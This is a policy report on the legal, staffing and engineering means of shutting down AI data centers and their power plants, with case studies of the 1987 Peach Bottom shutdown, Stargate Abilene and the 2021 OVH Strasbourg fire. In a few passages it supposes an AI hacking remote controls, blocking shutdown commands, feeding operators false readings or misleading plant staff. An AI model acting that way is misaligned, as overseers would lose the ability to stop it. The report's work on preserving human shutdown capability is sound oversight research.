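PJM, the grid operator, can instruct Susquehanna to produce less power, but a person at the plant has to turn the reactor down. Equipment that could change the reactor's power, even if it is not one of the main controls, may be used only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) notes that 50.54 does not currently allow "load following," in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals.

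The NRC can suspend or revoke a plant's license "for cause," and every license is subject to the agency's orders. Under 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC sends the owner an order that sets out the violations, hazards or other facts behind it, and the owner can demand a hearing. Normally the order does not take effect until the owner has had that chance. But the NRC can make it effective immediately if it finds that "public health, safety, or interest" requires this, or that the violation was willful.

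The owner can ask the NRC's hearing judges to lift an immediately effective order on the ground that it rests on suspicion or error instead of adequate evidence. The reactor stays off during the dispute unless the judges lift the order. At Southaven, by contrast, the turbines keep running by default while the legal dispute continues.

The NRC can suspend a license for a few reasons that have little or nothing to do with how well the operators run the reactor. If a plant's emergency planning is inadequate and the owner does not fix it within four months, the NRC has to decide whether to shut the plant down. The NRC may also suspend the license if a court finds that the owner broke antitrust law in its licensed business.

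The broadest power applies only in a war or national emergency declared by Congress. The NRC may then suspend a license, or take control of the plant or its nuclear material, if it judges this necessary for the country's defense. An emergency declared by the president alone is not enough, and Congress last declared war in 1942. The government could also use this power to keep a reactor running against its owner's wishes, and might do so in a conflict to protect the power supply of a nearby data center that the military depended on.

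### Peach Bottom, 1987

The NRC shut down the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in southeastern Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on the job. Peach Bottom is also on the Susquehanna River, but it is a different plant from Susquehanna.

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office was told that operators had been seen asleep in the control room. Seven days later the agency ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refueling, and the order kept it off. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), operators and supervisors had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, mostly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Managers knew or should have known.

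The NRC ordered the shutdown before any accident had happened. In its later evaluation of the company's restart plan, the agency said it had lost "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. Victor Stello, who headed the agency's staff, issued the order himself, so the commissioners did not have to vote first.

The 36 hours allowed time for an orderly cooldown. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that Unit 3 had to reach "cold shutdown" by the deadline, with its cooling water below the boiling point. The chain reaction and power generation would have stopped well before then. The deadline came about eight and a half days after the tip.

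Restarting took far longer. Before the company could ask to restart either reactor, it had to give the NRC a detailed plan for complying with the rules. It revised its plan in April 1988, and the NRC finished its evaluation that October. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had no set criteria for what should happen after a shutdown. In practice, the NRC inspected the plant several times, held public meetings and made the company work through its backlog of repairs, which was larger than the company had thought.

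The commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the order on April 17, 1989, after 748 days. The company still had to complete a technical checklist before it could run the plant at full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC also proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and fined 33 current or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reports that the NRC had never fined individual operators before.

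Peach Bottom is the clearest case of a US agency quickly shutting down a large power plant over its owner's conduct. Unlike the regulators at Southaven, the NRC wanted to use its authority. It also stations inspectors at nuclear plants, so it can check whether the owner has obeyed.

But the NRC has considerable discretion over when to use this power. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* criticizes the agency for being much more lenient in 2007, when the people asleep at Peach Bottom were security guards, and says the reason for the difference "isn't apparent." The reason may be that guards don't control the reactor, but the example suggests that nobody should count on a shutdown just because the NRC has grounds for one.

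A single problem can also shut down several plants. In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because their designers had used a faulty method to calculate whether the pipes would survive an earthquake. If many data centers one day use reactors of the same design, a flaw in that design could lead the NRC to shut down all those reactors at about the same time.

### What an order would do to Amazon's computers

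If the NRC ordered Talen to shut down both Susquehanna reactors, PJM would lose up to 2,494 MW, or about 1.6% of the roughly 160,000 MW its customers use at the summer peak. Other power stations would make up the difference. Electricity prices might rise, and Talen would probably have to buy power elsewhere to meet its contract with Amazon. The campus's computers would keep running if the campus now gets its power from the grid.

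The contract determines which company Amazon pays, not which power plant physically supplies the computers. Each reactor shuts down for several weeks about every two years to refuel, and no sensible customer would build a data center that had to shut down with it.

A shutdown order would have had more effect under the direct arrangement, but only if it covered both reactors. Either reactor alone can produce about 1,247 MW, enough for the entire 960 MW campus, and Amazon was allowed to take only 300 MW from the plant. With both off, the campus would have had to find another supply or switch to backup power, which some Virginia data centers have run on for days.

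The order would also need a nuclear reason. A dangerous AI system in Amazon's buildings would not be a violation by Talen or a fault in the reactors. The NRC can act only within the powers that Congress gave it, and courts have read those powers narrowly, even though the phrase "public health, safety, or interest" sounds broad. In *New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), a federal appeals court held that the NRC's predecessor was responsible for the hazards of radiation and not for the warm water a plant would release into a river. A customer's software has even less to do with the reactor than that water did, so it is almost certainly outside the NRC's authority too.

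The NRC would have proper grounds to order a shutdown if an AI system interfered with the plant itself, for example by getting into its computers or misleading its staff. The order would make the reactor safer, but the data center would still be connected to the grid.

A shutdown of this kind would also affect people who have nothing to do with Amazon. By ERCOT's rule of thumb, Susquehanna can serve about 620,000 homes, and losing it when summer power supplies are tight could contribute to blackouts. PPL could disconnect the campus alone, without shutting down the reactors.

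### Why existing plants need outside power

A large reactor like Susquehanna's cannot support an off-grid campus, because the plant itself depends on the grid for safety. Stopping the chain reaction does not stop the heat. The fuel contains radioactive fragments left over from earlier fission, and these keep breaking down and releasing energy, called decay heat. A standard approximation gives it as a share of the reactor's full heat output:

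share = 0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

Here *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown, and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor ran beforehand. Each Susquehanna reactor makes about 3,950 MW of heat at full power, a little under a third of which becomes electricity. After a year of running, the decay heat would be roughly:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full heat | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
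| 1 second | 6.4% | 250 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 42 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 19 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 10 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 5 MW |

After a day, this is still enough heat to boil away about 30 metric tons of water an hour. If the pumps stop and nothing replaces the water, the fuel eventually overheats and melts. NRC design rules therefore require two separate connections to the transmission network and emergency generators on site. If one of those connections fails, a typical license gives the owner 72 hours to repair it before the reactor has to shut down.

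The disaster at Fukushima in Japan showed why these rules exist. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators powered the cooling systems until a tsunami flooded most of the generators. Three reactor cores melted over the next few days.

Because a nuclear plant needs outside power, a data center beside an existing reactor is always close to the public grid, even if its own supply comes straight from the plant. That need also limits what a grid operator can safely do. It can disconnect a gas plant and leave the owner to deal with the consequences. If it cut every line to a nuclear plant, the reactors would normally shut down, but their cooling would then depend on the emergency generators. It would be much safer to have the plant's operators shut down the reactors and to leave the lines connected.

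### Part 53 and smaller crews

Many new reactors will not have these limits. Developers are designing small ones that need no pumps to remove decay heat after a shutdown, because air or naturally circulating coolant carries it away. The NRC has already accepted that a small design from NuScale does not need outside power to stay safe. A reactor like that could power a campus with no grid connection.

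New staffing rules may also leave fewer people on site. The NRC published Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, on March 30, 2026, and it took effect on April 29, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026). Developers can use Part 53 instead of the older rules.

Under Part 53, each developer proposes a staffing plan instead of following a table of minimum numbers. If the plant relies on people to deal with accidents, the developer must analyze how operators would do the work and show that the proposed crew is large enough. Once the NRC approves the plan, the owner must keep to it.

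Some plants may not need individually licensed operators. According to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk Informed Technology Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, Part 53 creates a category for reactors whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action in an accident. Their owners can use "generally licensed reactor operators," who work under a license that covers the whole group. The owner trains and tests these operators, so the NRC does not have to examine each one.

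PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that the rules also raise the possibility of remote operation. A company might then run reactors at several campuses from one control room, perhaps in another state. The staff there could shut down a reactor even if people at the data center were unwilling or unable to act. But the campus might have nobody qualified to work the controls, and the remote staff would need a reliable connection to the reactor. How well this would work in an emergency will depend on the design, especially on whether the reactor shuts itself down when the connection fails.

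Part 53 also allows load following. The main condition, set out in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, is that a licensed person or an automatic system can immediately block a demand for a change in output if it could threaten the plant's safety or the equipment cannot meet it. An outside signal could therefore raise or lower a reactor's output without a person touching the controls, which the older rules do not allow.

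At an off-grid campus, the signals would most likely come from the data center, since it would be the only customer. If its power use went up, the reactor would raise its output, whatever the computers were doing. The automatic system would block the increase only for safety or equipment reasons. In principle, someone outside the campus could use the same connection to turn the reactor down, but only if the owner had agreed to accept their signals.

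In April 2026 the NRC also proposed separate rules for microreactors, the smallest kind of reactor. *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the rules are meant to help bring small reactors to data centers, the military, disaster areas and places without a grid, and that the NRC could issue a license within six months to a year. In the summer, the NRC published a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing more generally (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The NRC is not known to have finalized either proposal by early December.

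### Reactors that the Energy Department authorizes

The newest American reactors do not have NRC licenses. Under a pilot program that began in 2025, the Department of Energy authorizes developers to build and test reactors under its own safety rules. The program aimed to have at least three reactors "critical," meaning able to sustain a chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.

Four reactors met the deadline, one more than that target. Aalo Atomics started the fourth, a test reactor at the Idaho National Laboratory, early on July 4, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). By early August, Oklo had started a fifth in Lockhart, Texas, a test reactor for making isotopes. Patel (2026) reports in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* that it was the program's first on private land.

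These tests are a long way from powering a data center. The Department of Energy (2026) called Aalo's test a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning the reactor sustained a chain reaction but made almost no heat. Aalo wants to sell its reactors to data centers and has said it will put an experimental data center beside its first power-producing plant in Idaho.

The NRC's operator licenses, staffing table and shutdown orders do not apply to the pilot reactors. The Energy Department would have to stop one itself, presumably by withdrawing the reactor's authorization. It might be reluctant to, because it is also responsible for getting the reactors built quickly and has offered federal land for AI data centers with their own power plants. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulating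 to the new NRC.

A company that wants to sell electricity from a commercial version of its reactor will generally still need an NRC license. A rule that the NRC finalized in October 2026 is meant to speed up licensing by letting applicants rely on work they did for an Energy or War Department authorization. When the NRC proposed the rule in April, Jeremy Bowen, who directs its office for advanced reactors, said "we're going to build on that work, not repeat it." *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently.

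An off-grid campus with licensed reactors would be the only place where an NRC shutdown order could stop the computers. Aalo's planned commercial reactors would produce about 10 MW each, so a one-gigawatt campus would need around 100 of them, plus spares. Losing one would matter no more than losing one gas engine at Stargate Frontier. But if one company held all the licenses, a single NRC order could cover every reactor, and the campus would have no grid to fall back on. The NRC would still need a reason related to the reactors, and an operator, on site or remote, would have to carry out the order.

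## Stargate Abilene: who is on site and who can switch it off

A gas plant does not need federally licensed operators, so its owner largely decides how many people to keep on site and what each may switch off. The campus in Abilene, Texas, where Stargate began, is a good place to see these choices because most of it is already running and its developer and main tenant have both advertised jobs there.

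Abilene has eight buildings with about 103 MW of computing each. Oracle said on September 10, 2026, that it had delivered six of them to its customer, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by November 1. Together, all eight would hold the equivalent of about one million H100s.

### Who works for whom

Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle leases it and owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. In early 2025 Data Center Dynamics reported that OpenAI had operational responsibility for Stargate as a whole, but that Oracle appeared to run this data center. Job ads and company statements suggest the following division of work:

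| People | Employer | What their work lets them stop |
|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | Contractors | Equipment they are still installing |
| Data center technicians and site leads | Oracle | Servers |
| Facilities engineers and electricians | Not public; could be Oracle, Crusoe or a contractor | Power and cooling equipment in the buildings |
| Plant control room operators, turbine operators and plant technicians | Crusoe | Gas turbines |
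| Guards | Not public; Oracle advertised for a physical security manager | Nothing, but they control who gets in |
| Engineers who run OpenAI's models | OpenAI, probably from its own offices | OpenAI's programs |

The draft *Federal Operating Permit* from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's air regulator, names yet another entity, the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, as the holder of the air permit. TCEQ's *Change of Name/Ownership* (2025) gives a Crusoe email address for the association's responsible official. A TCEQ order to stop the turbines would therefore go to the association, but Crusoe's staff would probably carry it out.

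### Counting the permanent jobs

Most of the people who have worked at Abilene are builders. In *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, Oracle executive Souders (2026) puts the peak at 9,000 workers. The crews work for Oracle's partners, and most will leave when they finish the buildings.

Estimates of the permanent workforce range from 57 to nearly 1,700. The figure of 57 was a guaranteed minimum, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The city's development corporation expected 100 skilled jobs from the first phase alone, and Crusoe expected more than 100 full-time jobs, including turbine plant operators. Construction Owners reported that a Texas Monthly contributor later put the total at about 300.

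Oracle's figures are much higher. Its fact sheet promised nearly 1,700 on-site jobs across the campus and a planned 600 MW expansion nearby (Oracle, 2025). *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Oracle's representatives expected 1,000 long-term jobs. The drop may be largely because the later figure leaves out the expansion.

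Even 1,000 people would be a lot for a data center. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that large ones often employ dozens to a few hundred people once they are running. Microsoft reported in 2024 that it had only 325 people in all its Texas data centers. Abilene is much bigger than a typical site, but Oracle also has a reason to estimate high, because the city gave the project an 85% tax abatement.

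Neither Oracle nor Crusoe appears to have published the number of permanent jobs it has filled. Their recruiting shows that the workforce is still growing. Oracle listed at least 35 openings for technicians in early 2025, plus several for night technicians. A group of trainees started that November, and Oracle later opened full-time technician jobs for them. Oracle's *Data Center Trainee* (2026) advertised three more groups, starting in June, August and November 2026.

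Only a fraction of the staff are on site at any moment. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. With vacations and sick days, it takes about five. If everyone worked rotating shifts, about 200 of a staff of 1,000 would be on site at a time, or about 60 of a staff of 300. But many people work only on weekdays, so fewer would be there at night.

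Most people on site could not shut down the campus. Technicians install and repair servers, and logistics staff receive parts. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) lists facilities engineers, who look after the electrical and cooling systems, and security teams that work around the clock. Shutting down the whole campus would require people from several of these groups, and they answer to different companies.

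### The gas plant and its crew

Crusoe finished ten gas turbines at Abilene in January 2026, with a combined capacity of 360 MW. GE Vernova was to supply half of them and Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, the rest. They are simple-cycle turbines, which do not use their exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine.

Oracle's fact sheet says that the campus draws mainly on the grid and that the turbines will ultimately be backup, in place of diesel generators. Data Center Dynamics reported that the permit application described the plant's purpose as "primary and backup power." Both descriptions fit a plant that provides bridge power first and backup later.

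A thermal image in Simon's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build AI power plants* (2026) shows one turbine running in late March. Two buildings with 206 MW of computing were operating at the time. If the other nine turbines were off, the plant was supplying less than a fifth of the power the computers could use.

The finished campus will have a capacity of about 1,200 MW, and the turbines could carry 30% of it. The utility therefore has far more leverage here than at the off-grid campus in Shackelford County. If it cut the campus off, the operators would have to shut down most of the load. To stop the remaining 30%, someone would also have to shut down the turbines or cut off their gas.

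That balance could change, because Crusoe plans about another gigawatt of generation. Cleanview lists about 1,180 MW of equipment for Abilene, but Thomas notes that 840 MW of Crusoe's turbines may go there "or other sites." Crusoe has applied to TCEQ for a permit to add generators at the same address. In March 2026, it announced a 900 MW plant with batteries for a new Microsoft campus next door, which will have 672 MW of computing (Crusoe, 2026). These plans probably overlap. If the new plant serves only Microsoft, Oracle's buildings will still depend mostly on the grid, while Microsoft's may be able to run without it.

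A shift leader has the most direct control at the existing plant. Crusoe's job ad *Control Room Operator* describes an on-site post for someone with about ten years of power plant experience, with pay of $50 to $58 an hour. The operator coordinates everyone on the shift, runs the equipment from computers and handles emergencies "with limited supervision." Crusoe also advertised for on-site maintenance technicians and for a *Turbine/Station Operator*. One person at a control desk can watch and stop several machines, so ten turbines do not need ten operators.

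The control room operator also issues "lockouts." Before people repair a machine, they put physical locks on its switches or valves so that nobody can start it. Under federal workplace safety rules, normally only the worker who attached a lock may remove it. Lockouts are meant to protect repair crews, but they could also help keep a plant off after a shutdown, because a physical lock is harder to undo than a software command.

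### Ten turbines or 813 engines

The choice of generator affects how many people a plant needs and how quickly they could stop it by hand. These four plants are at very different stages, and only Abilene's 360 MW plant is complete.

| Site | Planned or built capacity | Machines | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 360 MW | 10 gas turbines | 36 MW |
| Meta, El Paso | 366 MW | 813 gas engines | 0.45 MW |
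| Shackelford County | 2,582 MW | 620 gas engines | 4.2 MW |
| Project Jupiter | 2,450 MW | Fuel cells | Many small units |

Plants with many small machines depend more on shared equipment and software for a fast shutdown. At one minute per machine, a worker could stop Abilene's turbines in ten minutes but would need more than 13 hours to stop El Paso's 813 engines. The El Paso crew would instead use a shared control system, open the breakers that serve whole groups of engines, or close a common fuel valve.

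Engines also need frequent maintenance. Holbrook and colleagues report that Jenbacher engines, the kind VoltaGrid is installing in Shackelford County, can need major work after 60,000 or 80,000 hours. At 8,000 hours a year, a fleet of 620 would need:

620 × 8,000 ÷ 80,000 = 62 major overhauls a year

At the shorter interval, the number rises to 83. Either way, once the fleet has aged, mechanics would start more than one major overhaul a week, on top of routine work such as changing oil and spark plugs. These mechanics would also know how to stop an engine safely.

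Fuel cells have no turbine shaft or pistons to maintain. They also need fewer workers from the trades in shortest supply, which Holbrook and colleagues count as an advantage. But Bloom's own staff do most of the upkeep, so a campus may employ few people who know how to run the fuel cells, and an orderly shutdown would depend more on Bloom's cooperation.

### Stopping a plant from somewhere else

A control room in another city is a third possibility, between a grid operator that can cut only the grid supply and a worker standing beside the machine. Its staff may be able to do some or all of four things:

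- watch temperatures, pressures and output
- advise the people on site
- start, stop or adjust the machines
- change the software that controls them

Suppliers of large turbines mostly do the first two. GE Vernova's engineers in Atlanta, for example, monitor customers' turbines around the world and warn plant staff about problems. The owner usually keeps control of starting and stopping the turbines. Many utilities run small gas turbines and hydroelectric plants from a central control room, with no operator on site for much of the day.

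Suppliers of smaller machines often have more control. Enchanted Rock, the company behind Meta's El Paso plant, has long used an operations center in Houston to start and stop backup generators at Texas stores and other businesses. Bloom monitors its fuel cells around the clock, and according to its filings for projects in Connecticut, its remote operators can start an emergency shutdown. A regulator or court might therefore be able to order Bloom to shut down its fuel cells at a site like Project Jupiter, even if nobody at the campus would cooperate.

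Crusoe's ads describe on-site work at Abilene. It is not publicly known whether GE Vernova, Solar Turbines or another Crusoe office can also stop the turbines. A supplier that was technically able to stop them would still need the right to do so. Unless its contract allowed the shutdown or a court or regulator had ordered it, the supplier could owe its customer damages, as a pipeline company could for closing a valve without cause.

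Suppliers have used such controls in commercial disputes. In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone had disabled them from China, and that a dispute between Deye and its American distributor followed. The inverters were small, but the case shows that a company can remotely stop machines on another continent.

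Remote control depends on networks and software, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop a dangerous AI system. An AI that was very good at hacking might block a shutdown command, restart the machines, or show the control room false readings so that remote staff didn't know anything was wrong. AI systems are already strong at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it would be unwise to assume that remote shutdown would work in an emergency.

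Losing the link does not normally stop the machines either. In February 2022, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat cut off remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, but the turbines kept generating in automatic mode. Their owners wanted this because a communications failure should not cause a power shortage, and a data center's owner would probably want the same. Designers could make generators stop when they lose contact with a control room, but then every network fault would threaten the power supply.

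People on site can use stop buttons and hand-operated breakers that do not depend on the outside network. They can also see and hear whether a turbine has stopped. A remote center is therefore better as an addition to an on-site crew than as a replacement for it.

### Emergency power off

The fastest way to stop the computers from inside a data center may be an emergency power-off button. The US rules for this button are mainly for fire safety and are in the National Electrical Code, a model code that Texas and most other states have adopted.

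The code requires the button only when designers use its special, more flexible wiring rules for computer rooms instead of the ordinary ones. Those designers must provide controls that disconnect all the electronic equipment in a room or zone and shut off the room's dedicated cooling and ventilation. Authorized staff and emergency responders must be able to reach the controls easily in a fire. If the room has an uninterruptible power supply, the controls must also disconnect its batteries from the load.

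There is also an exception for "critical operations data systems," which include computers that a business needs to keep running. Rooms with these systems can do without the remote controls if they have an approved shutdown procedure, smoke detection and fire suppression, among other things. Qualified staff must also be available at all times to meet emergency responders and tell them how to disconnect the power.

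Operators have good reason to limit these controls, because someone can press a button by mistake or out of anger. In April 2007 a contractor in a dispute with his employer used the emergency control at the data center of California's grid operator. This shut down the computers that ran its electricity market, and specialists spent hours restoring them. Customers did not lose power, but prosecutors charged him with a federal crime.

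Accidental shutdowns are expensive at an AI data center too. At Thomas's revenue estimate, one of Abilene's 103 MW buildings earns about $118,000 to $141,000 an hour. A shutdown could last several hours because staff have to find out what happened, check the equipment and restart the systems in sequence. Operators therefore cover the buttons, keep them in controlled areas or divide the building into zones so that one button stops only part of it.

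Under the code, the operator decides which employees are authorized. Company procedures usually allow staff to cut the power if there is a fire or someone could be electrocuted. A technician who cut it because an AI system was behaving dangerously might be acting outside those procedures, and could be fired or sued. An operator could prevent this by naming in advance the people who may order a shutdown for that reason and protecting anyone who carries it out. It is not publicly known whether Oracle or Crusoe has such a procedure at Abilene.

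Pressing a data center's power-off button does not stop the power plant, which has separate controls and can keep supplying other rooms and buildings. For generators above 15 kilowatts, the code requires an emergency stop outside the equipment room or enclosure, and a person has to reset it before the generator can restart. A campus the size of Abilene would need many power-off buttons to cover every room, so shutting down the whole site at the main breakers would be faster if their operators agreed.

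### Robots and automated operation

Robots have taken over a few jobs in data centers. At Naver's GAK Sejong site in South Korea, which opened in 2023, one kind of robot takes servers in and out of storage and another carries them around the building. By 2026, some American operators were using four-legged robots to patrol their sites and inspect equipment. These robots save staff a lot of walking but have no role in deciding whether to cut the power.

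Software now does more of the work of running equipment. In 2018 Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several of its data centers, and human operators could take back control at any time. Generators already start and share the load automatically, and they shut themselves down when a measurement passes a safe limit.

Automation also creates maintenance work. *Controls Technician*, a job ad for another company's data centers, lists wiring a control panel, tracing an alarm through the building's software and calibrating sensors as skills for the job. Someone with those skills could be especially useful if an AI interfered with the controls, because they would know which equipment they could still operate by hand.

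In 2026, Oracle was still training people at Abilene to install and repair servers. Robots may eventually do much of that work, and the night crew could shrink from dozens to a handful. A small crew could still shut down the campus if it included people with access to the main breakers and the turbine controls. If nobody were on site, a shutdown would depend on the remote link or on how quickly someone could get there.

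One rule in the electrical code makes it harder to run a data center with no one on site. An operator that uses the exception for critical systems must keep qualified people available at all times. Without them, it would have to install the emergency controls or give up the special wiring rules and follow the ordinary ones, which require neither a power-off button for the computer room nor a person to meet the fire department.

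## The 2021 Strasbourg data center fire: firefighters without a main switch

On March 10, 2021, a fire broke out at a data center in Strasbourg, France, owned by OVH (now OVHcloud), a French company that rents out servers. OVH, the electricity company and the fire service all wanted the power off, but cutting it took them at least an hour and a half. The site had four working buildings, SBG1 to SBG4, and a fifth under construction. The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in SBG1, but injured nobody.

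The most detailed account is *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French government's bureau for investigating industrial accidents. The fire service of the Bas-Rhin department, which fought the fire, also published a short report. The two reports differ on when the power went off.

### The night of the fire

A guard and two technicians were on duty. Security cameras recorded fires starting at almost the same moment in two ground-floor rooms of SBG2. One room held batteries, and the other held the uninterruptible power supply connected to them. BEA-RI could not establish the cause. These are the main events in its timeline:

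| Time (a.m.) | Electricity | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| 12:35 | Site running normally | Alarm sounds |
| 12:58–12:59 | Order goes out to cut the site's supply | First fire crew arrives |
| 1:13 | OVH disables SBG2's backup supply | Crew waits with a hose ready |
| 1:27–1:28 | Utility crew arrives; OVH disables backup at the other buildings | Firefighters spray the front of SBG2 |
| 1:42 | Grid supply still on | The whole floor above is burning |
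| 1:50 | Utility cuts the grid supply | Firefighters have just called for a pump boat |
| 2:14 | SBG2 still has current | All of SBG2 is burning, and the fire is spreading to SBG1 |
| 2:30 | Site is electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate | Crews start using water on a large scale |
| 3:28 | No current left on site | Pump boat is at work |
| 10:02 | Site remains off | Fire is out |

Firefighters needed the power off because water conducts electricity. They found electric arcs more than a meter long around the outside door of the power room, according to TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*, which quotes the fire service's report. They could spray the front of the building from a distance, but not flood it.

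The building and its water supply were also problems. SBG2 had wooden floors, openings that let outside air flow through to cool the servers, and no automatic extinguishing system. The nearest hydrant delivered too little water. BEA-RI thought that even an adequate water supply would probably not have saved the building, because crews could not have used it soon enough.

### Turning off three supplies

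SBG2 could draw power from the grid, diesel generators and batteries. Two 20,000-volt lines carried the grid supply, and either could replace the other. To make the building safe, people had to cut the grid supply, stop the generators from starting, and wait for the batteries to run down.

The quickest place to cut the grid supply would have been the substations beside the buildings. Before the utility's crew arrived, someone asked whether the utility could work on the substation that fed SBG2. The utility said no, because the equipment belonged to OVH. By the time the crew arrived, the fire was too close, and the crew could not get permission to cut the supply at OVH's substation. The utility then remotely cut both lines at its own substation upstream.

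The external shutdown of the grid supply worked. It came 52 minutes after the order and 23 minutes after the utility's crew reached the site. Because the utility cut the power remotely, most of that time must have gone into traveling, inspecting the scene and deciding where to cut.

Cutting the grid supply much earlier might not have helped, because the generators would have started automatically. OVH's staff had to disable them first and did not finish until 1:28. If the staff had refused, the site would have kept running on diesel after the utility cut the grid supply.

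The batteries were the last source of power. SBG2 had 800 lead-acid batteries of 30 kg each, or 24 metric tons. Nobody at the scene had a precise figure for how long they would last. The utility estimated about 20 minutes, but firefighters still found current 24 minutes after the grid cut. Batteries last longer when they have less to power:

running time ≈ stored energy ÷ load

If the fire had already knocked out half the servers, for example, the rest could have run at least twice as long.

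It is unclear exactly when the last current stopped. *OVH data center fire (2021) report* (Donelan, 2022) summarizes press coverage of the fire service's account, in which the utility's supply was effectively off only at 3:28 and the power equipment still held current even then. BEA-RI's time of 1:50 for the grid cut is probably right, because BEA-RI interviewed the utility, which operated the breakers. But BEA-RI reports both that the site was safe from about 2:30 and that the current was gone from 3:28. Full isolation therefore took between 92 minutes and two and a half hours from the order.

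### Why redundancy slows a shutdown

The site had no main switch that was easy to reach in a fire. Such a switch would have solved the firefighters' problem, but data center designers try hard to avoid anything that can stop the whole site at once. In the most reliable designs, any single component can fail without stopping the servers.

The arithmetic that makes such a building reliable also makes it hard to turn off. Suppose a site has three independent power supplies, any of which can run it, and each is out of order 1% of the time. All three are out together only one-millionth of the time:

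0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose an emergency crew has a 90% chance of turning off each supply within half an hour. Its chance of turning off all three is only 73%:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

These percentages are only illustrative, and real failures are often linked, as when one fire blocks access to several switches. But each extra supply gives the crew another task it must get right. The crew also has to know to disable the generators before cutting the grid, because otherwise the cut starts their engines.

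OVH had good reason to want its generators to start without human help. In November 2017, the Strasbourg site lost its grid supply and the generators failed to take over. Carnino and Marquet (2019) studied the outage as an example of how much supposedly automated systems depend on repair workers. Customers wanted the backup to be more automatic after that failure, but firefighters in 2021 needed people to be able to override it.

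Engineers can partly reconcile these aims. One protected control can open separate breakers on the grid lines and batteries and lock out the generators. The supplies stay independent in normal use, and the crew has only one control to operate. But someone could then stop the whole site by mistake. Fire Engineering's *Response Considerations for Data Centers* reports that a building's engineer "did not like" it when a firefighter on a tour pretended to press an emergency power-off button.

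Even a perfect control that immediately disconnected the batteries from the servers would leave the cells charged, and they could still shock someone or feed a fire.

### The cost of cutting everything

The only way to cut the power at Strasbourg was to isolate the whole site. This took down services in all four buildings, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics (DCD). SBG4 had no physical damage, but OVH did not expect to restore its power until March 15, five days after the fire, Data Center Knowledge reported. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable, though some were on servers that the fire had destroyed.

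Outages like this can affect people who don't know where their data is stored. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data center cut hospitals off from records of whether dying patients wanted life-sustaining treatment, according to *Digital Infernos*, published by CTIF, an international association of fire services. Officials deciding whether to cut a whole site's power have to weigh this kind of harm, and they may have only minutes to find out who depends on the site.

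### What the investigators wanted

BEA-RI concluded that a data center's staff need to be able to disconnect it from the grid without waiting for an outside company. This makes sense for a fire, but it is almost the opposite of what someone would want if the operator might not cooperate. Some proposals for AI emergencies would give outsiders a switch instead.

The bureau recommended that OVH write and practice emergency procedures for making the Strasbourg site electrically safe. It also asked OVH to audit the fire risk at all its sites and apply the lessons to new buildings. It recommended that fire services prepare a plan for each data center with the operator's help and test it regularly.

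BEA-RI made one recommendation to the government. French rules already required fire-resistant rooms for charging batteries, and BEA-RI wanted the same protection for rooms holding the charging equipment, because one of the two fires had started in such a room. It did not recommend a law requiring every data center to have a main switch.

OVH (2022) replied in July, two months after the report. The company disputed some findings about hydrants and fire-resistant walls, but not the finding that the site lacked an accessible main cut-off. It said it was introducing procedures for cutting the power quickly and had rewritten its electrical documents so fire crews could understand them. Fire services had visited all its sites worldwide within four months of the fire.

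OVH was also working on cut-off controls for separate zones, placed away from the equipment they disconnect. These would let firefighters turn off power to the burning part of a site without interrupting service for customers in other zones. But to turn off the whole site, a crew would have to operate every zone's control, unless OVH also linked them to a master control.

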